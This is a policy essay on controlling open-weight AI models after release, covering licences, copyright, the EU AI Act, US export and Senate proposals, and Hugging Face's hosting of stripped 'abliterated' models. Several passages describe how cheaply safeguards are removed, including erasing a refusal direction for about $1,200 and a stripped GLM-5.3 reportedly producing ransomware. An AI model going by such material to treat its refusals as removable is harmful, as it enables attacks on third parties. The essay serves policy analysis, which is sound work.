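Suppose a company has built a language model that is somewhat better at hacking than any open-weight model. It has filtered specialised biology out of the training data and found that a copy with its safeguards removed gives no useful help with biological weapons. It can publish the model now, give it to defenders for three months before publishing, or offer it only through a service.

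All the figures here are invented. Publishing the model instead of offering it as a service brings users and researchers extra benefits worth $20 million a month. It also leads to extra attacks that cost other people $30 million a month, falling to $10 million once defenders have had the model for three months. The company expects a rival to publish an equally capable model in nine months, after which the company's own choice makes no further difference.

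If the developer publishes the model at once, the benefit over nine months is $180 million and the harm is $150 million (three months at $30 million and six at $10 million), for a net benefit of $30 million. If it first gives defenders a three-month head start, six months of benefit ($120 million) minus six months of reduced harm ($60 million) gives a net benefit of $60 million. Keeping the model on a service counts as zero. Each further row of the table changes one assumption.

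| Assumption | Publish now | Defenders first, then publish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | +$30 million | +$60 million | Defenders first |
| Attackers already have most of this help, so the harm is $10 million a month from the start | +$90 million | +$60 million | Publish now |
| Defenders cannot repair the flaws, so the harm stays at $30 million a month | −$90 million | −$60 million | Service only |
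| The rival will publish in three months | −$30 million | 0 | Do not publish first |
| Publishing adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of a $100 billion disaster | −$870 million | −$540 million | Service only |

The row about the rival shows a weakness in the common argument for release that somebody else will publish soon anyway. An early rival reduces the harm added by the company's release, but it also reduces the benefit, because users would soon have had a similar model. In this example, the rival removes the later months from the calculation, and in those months publishing would have done more good than harm.

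The chance of a disaster matters more than any other figure in the table, and the company knows least about it. Letting defenders go first leaves a gain of $10 million for each month the model is public. A one in 10,000 chance each month of a $100 billion disaster would cancel that gain. A test like OpenAI's can show that an altered model still falls short of an expert, but the company cannot use it to tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The company's best reasons to believe the lower figure are the biology it left out of the training data and the result of its test on the stripped copy. If that test had gone badly, no plausible benefit to ordinary users would have justified publishing the model.

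## What can law, licences and hosting sites do after release?

A developer or government that regrets a release cannot recall the copies, but it can still put pressure on the people and companies involved. These are the developer that published the model, the person who altered it, the website that stores the altered files, any company that may run them for paying customers, and the user who types the requests. The developer, the hosting sites and the cloud companies can be identified and sent legal demands. The person who removes a model's safeguards may live in another country and use a pseudonym, and a user who runs the altered model at home may never be discovered.

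### What the licences demand

Every published model comes with a licence that sets out what holders may do. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans many uses, including terrorism, child exploitation, fraud and malicious code. It also bans any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who removes Llama 4's refusals therefore breaks the terms even if they never ask it anything harmful. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans much the same uses but has no such clause. Meta makes these policies binding by writing them into the licence, as in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*.

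The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page has no list of harmful uses. Holders must obey the law and keep the copyright notice, but may "fine-tune, or otherwise modify" the model as they like. The detailed terms are about money, and require a company that sells access to language models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 asked large companies only to display the model's name.

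Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This permissive licence requires users to keep the notice and accept that there is no warranty.

| | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | Long list of bans | Must obey the law | No terms |
| Removing refusals | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Large companies | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Separate agreement for sellers of model access above $20 million a year | No terms |
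| People and companies based in the EU | No rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text | Same as elsewhere | Same as elsewhere |

Z.ai has therefore given up any contractual right to object to stripped copies of GLM-5.3, including those that people advertise for hacking. It could choose a stricter licence for its next model, but people who already have GLM-5.3 would keep their existing permission. Fraud and hacking are still crimes, whatever the licence allows.

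Developers have recently put more effort into collecting money from large companies than into banning misuse. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in August 2026 that Alibaba had put a revenue limit on its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, while leaving a smaller one under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Moonshot was discussing a revenue share of up to 30% with cloud companies including Microsoft. Meta has moved the other way by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

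The commercial terms are probably the easier ones to enforce. A cloud company advertises which models it sells, has revenue that a court can examine, and wants good relations with the developer so that it can sell the next model too. None of this applies to a person who removes a model's refusals. There is no well-known case of a developer winning a court judgment against someone for this. Even if Meta identified such a person, it would struggle to show how much money it had lost, because it gives the model away.

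A licence's ban on harmful uses still has some value. Company lawyers read licences, so a ban discourages honest firms from careless uses. It also gives a hosting site a simple reason to remove a file when the developer complains. It does very little to stop someone who already plans to commit a serious crime.

### Copyright and contracts

The strength of a licence depends partly on whether copyright protects the weights. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and if one of them passes the file to a friend, the friend may not have agreed to it. If copyright also protects the weights, the developer could act against the friend too, because copyright binds everyone who makes a copy.

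American copyright law protects works with a human author and at least a little creativity. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 case about a picture, a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine cannot be the author. The main argument against protecting a model's weights is that software sets these numbers during training, and no person chooses any of them. A developer could reply that its engineers chose the training text, the model's design and the examples of good answers, much as a photographer chooses a scene and leaves the camera to record it. American courts do not appear to have settled the matter.

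Developers have some reason to avoid testing in court whether copyright protects model weights. Meta is not known to have sued after GitHub restored the contested LLaMA project, and a ruling against it would have weakened its position on every later Llama model. NovelAI's takedown request had a stronger legal basis because it also concerned program code, which copyright clearly covers.

### Are refusals a lock?

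In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 also bans people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This makes it risky to crack a game's copy protection or publish tools for doing so. A developer might argue that a model's refusals are such a measure, and that tools for removing them are therefore illegal.

The argument looks weak for an open-weight model. The law covers measures that control access to a *work*, and anyone who has an open-weight model can already read every number in the file. Refusals affect what the model writes in reply to a request. The developer does not normally own those replies, which don't exist until the model produces them.

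An older case about printers supports the same conclusion. Lexmark had programmed its printers to reject other companies' toner cartridges, and it sued the maker of a chip that got around the check. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against Lexmark on this point because the check did not control access to the printer's program, which anyone who had bought a printer could read straight from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door is open.

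In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a related request from researchers who wanted permission to study AI systems by bypassing their safeguards. It refused to recommend an exemption, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms of service and account bans, not from the law against circumvention.

The law fits encrypted models much better. A phone app that decrypts its weights in memory, or a model locked to a protected chip, has a real barrier to accessing the file. Someone who broke that barrier could face a claim, provided that copyright covers the weights or something else it protects. The models that people alter most lack such a barrier, so this law helps their developers least.

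### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on general-purpose models, and it also covers models from developers outside Europe. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open licence and make its weights and design public.

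Adding safety terms to a licence does not help a model qualify for this exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that restrict users above a certain size or require separate commercial agreements for some uses. The licences for Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, but the MIT licence does.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Training gpt-oss-120b took a roughly estimated 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, if its chips averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second over 2.1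 million chip-hours.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to make sure that models they released before August 2, 2025, comply. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling a published model would remove the developer's own download page but not the copies other people have.

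Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, but only for the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold in the guidelines, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

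Removing refusals comes nowhere near this. Vonk put the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Suppose that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The budget then buys 600 hours, or

600 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 operations

That is nearly 4,000 times less than the fallback figure for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines' fallback for ordinary general-purpose models is lower, at a third of 10^23, but the work would still need almost 40 times as much compute to count. Erasing the refusal direction may involve hardly any training.

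The rule is sensible for its main purpose, sparing small companies paperwork when they fine-tune a model on their own documents. A much lower computing limit would cover thousands of these companies and still miss the ways of removing refusals that need the least computing. The amount of computing is a poor indicator of whether a modification is dangerous. A rule that applied to anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result would address the problem better. Officials would still have to find the person, and the rule would need exceptions for researchers.

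The Act therefore focuses mainly on the original developer before release. This seems right, because only the developer can still decide not to publish the model.

### Washington in 2026

American policy has had conflicting aims because officials worry both about what the strongest models can do and about China supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on.

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 meant to address AI's catastrophic risks. In August the White House showed technology companies a framework for vetting the hacking abilities of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that companies would take part voluntarily and that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models. The White House had not yet published the framework, so the exact scope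 of the exemption is uncertain. The article describes the exemption as covering open models in general, with no condition that an American company made them.

The report noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Nine days after the report appeared, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The framework would not have covered Z.ai anyway, because it was voluntary and focused on American developers. But the exemption means that an American company could publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without the review that makers of closed models are expected to accept. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because makers of closed models can still correct a mistake after release.

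A bill under discussion in the Senate would go much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws and cover models with the most advanced abilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as having such models in the United States.

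Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on the bill in mid-September, and nobody had published a text. They had not agreed on important details, including how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. A power to block releases is more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The bill would miss some open-weight releases if the Senate defined "most advanced" by comparison with the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was months behind those models but could still build working exploits.

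### What export controls can reach

A government can have a lot of control over a hosted model. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

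The same letter would have had no effect if Anthropic had already published the weights. American export rules generally don't cover information that is freely available to the public, and a regulation could not retrieve copies already downloaded. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

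Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One is weights that a developer has not yet published. Another is computing power, since the United States can restrict sales of advanced chips and perhaps foreign customers' access to American data centres. Scarce chips would limit how many copies of a large model a hostile state could run, and might slow the training of the next one. They would not stop a criminal who needs a single copy for a few days and can rent a machine under a false name.

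The US government could instead try to ban foreign models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley in July about banning Chinese open-weight models. A ban could hurt American companies, which would have to stop building products on Kimi or Qwen. Most attackers would ignore it, while defenders would lose tools that some of them rely on. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to investigate its own break-in.

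Members of Congress have also tried a milder approach, with a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Are weights speech?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would face an objection under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get a licence before they speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

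The argument that weights are speech draws on cases about program code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a weaker candidate for protection because no person wrote them and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's answers can reflect its developer's choices about what it should say.

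Protection as speech would not rule out regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code for decrypting DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the code, because the order targeted what the code did on a computer and not any idea it expressed. A government could use the same argument to defend limits on a model that builds exploits, but it would have much more trouble defending limits imposed because of a model's political answers.

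In other areas, the Supreme Court has required quick decisions from officials who license speech and prompt review by a judge. The Senate draft's right to go to court would meet part of this requirement. Short deadlines would also matter to developers, because a model can lose much of its commercial value during a year of litigation. Vagle's advice also seems sound in practice, because if Congress ignored the issue and a court later struck the law down, developers could publish models before Congress passed a replacement, and no later law could undo those releases.

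### A proposal to trade antitrust relief for open weights

Some people want the government to encourage more American releases. The leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that companies claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

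The proposal assumes that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable. If it worked, it would improve safety because outsiders would evaluate each model before release, which OpenAI only partly arranged for gpt-oss, and the companies could share information about attacks and distillation attempts.

The plan's weak point is its schedule, because a company that had to release a model to the public by a certain date would want an evaluator likely to pass it, and the government would be reluctant to withdraw the protection over one late release. The evaluators would also have to test copies with the safeguards removed, because users would remove them within the first week and a pass for the original would then mean little. The plan would not give anyone new control over a model after its release.

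On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from these models, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This position is largely consistent with the group's decades of campaigning against software piracy, because it opposed copying without the owner's permission, and the developers of open-weight models give permission. Still, it shows that some of the companies with the most experience of losing control of their products now see an advantage in models that anyone can copy.

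### China's rules and Z.ai's argument

Chinese law matters here because Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. A company such as Z.ai therefore has to control its chatbot's output to Chinese users, but the measures contain no equivalent system for approving weights that foreigners download.

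Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defends open release as fairer, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools that a few makers of closed models would otherwise control. But Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 was voluntary, so another Chinese developer could publish a similar model without delay.

### Hugging Face and the stripped models

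Hosting sites can act faster than legislators and do not have to prove a crime. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer. Many were still on the site in November.

The site's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Someone who removes a model's refusals isn't necessarily designing it for any of these purposes, and the policy doesn't clearly distinguish between the two.

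In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other stripped models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. A different uploader said a GLM-5.3 derivative was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left others. It may have removed more unnoticed, but an uploader could reasonably conclude that a model is more likely to be removed for its name than for what it does.

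Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees a large difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone. This difference is the best reason for removal, since many curious or impulsive people would not search obscure forums for a copy.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used to remove a model's refusals, told Stokel-Walker that doing so "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. Mass takedowns by hosting sites would hurt the novelists, patients and researchers who have honest uses for such models, and would move downloads to places where nobody counts them. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, felt "a bit torn".

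The break-in at Hugging Face supports keeping open-weight models available, but it is much weaker evidence for keeping models stripped of their safeguards available, because the company managed with the ordinary GLM-5.2. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on the company's site, Boudier (2026) uses the break-in to urge security teams to have an open model ready.

A better rule would depend on what a model can do. The site could leave up a stripped copy of a small model from 2023 with a warning, because it adds almost nothing to anybody's ability to attack a network. For a stripped copy of the open-weight model most capable at hacking, the site could limit downloads to researchers and security companies that give their names and explain their work. One of the remaining GLM-5.3 copies already makes users accept conditions before they can download it, but this is a very low barrier because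 they only have to click a button.

This would require the site to know which original each stripped model came from. Most uploaders name the original, because a famous name attracts downloads. If they began to hide it, the site would have to use researchers' tests for whether one model was derived from another, which are sometimes wrong.

Image models made to undress or imitate real people are easier to judge, because they have few legitimate uses. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, that researchers had found models on Hugging Face that would generate deepfakes of people without their consent. A site can remove such models without settling the argument about censorship.

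Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives it control of the largest public collection of open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so it profits when people run more of them. But it is also a large company with government customers and a reputation to protect, so public pressure may work better on it than it did on Hugging Face as an independent start-up.

### Companies that run models for others

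The law can also act on the companies that run large models for other people. The Kimi K3 file takes up 1.56 terabytes, and very few people own a computer that could run the model at a useful speed, so most users will pay a company to run it. Willison counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, when the weights came out.

Providers that run open-weight models for customers can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. A law that required this for the most capable models would cover a modest number of companies, but honest customers would lose some privacy, which is one of the main reasons they use open-weight models. The law would also become less effective as smaller models improved, and GLM-5.3 Flash is already good enough to attack a browser.

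Some companies sell access to AI models without safeguards. In October 2026, one called Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*). Unlike an anonymous uploader, such a company supplies the hardware as well as the model. It is also much easier to take action against, through its bank, its cloud supplier or a court.

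Companies that run an open-weight model for their own staff mostly need protection from accidents. TechInformed cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that is relevant to anyone deploying Kimi K3 as an agent. The advice is that a company should decide who owns the system and who can stop it, give it as few permissions as possible, and use passwords that expire. These measures still work if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, because they don't depend on them.

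### Criminal law and models made for abuse

Criminal law mostly applies to what people do with a model. Fraud, hacking and threats are crimes whether or not the offender used AI, but the police have to find the offender first, usually after someone has already been harmed.

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also gave websites a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps victims limit the spread of an image, but it does not require sites to remove the model that produced it.

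Private use is harder to prosecute in the United States. In a Wisconsin case, prosecutors accused a man of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who did not exist. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. Images of real children do not have this protection. The charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor went ahead, and prosecutors appealed against the dismissal.

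Britain has tried to act earlier, against the model itself. A bill that the government introduced in February 2025 included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The police could then charge someone who holds a model tuned on abuse material without finding images it had produced. The offence does not cover general image models, even if offenders could misuse them, so ordinary users would be unaffected. Offenders could also download a general model without committing this offence until they altered it or obtained an altered version.
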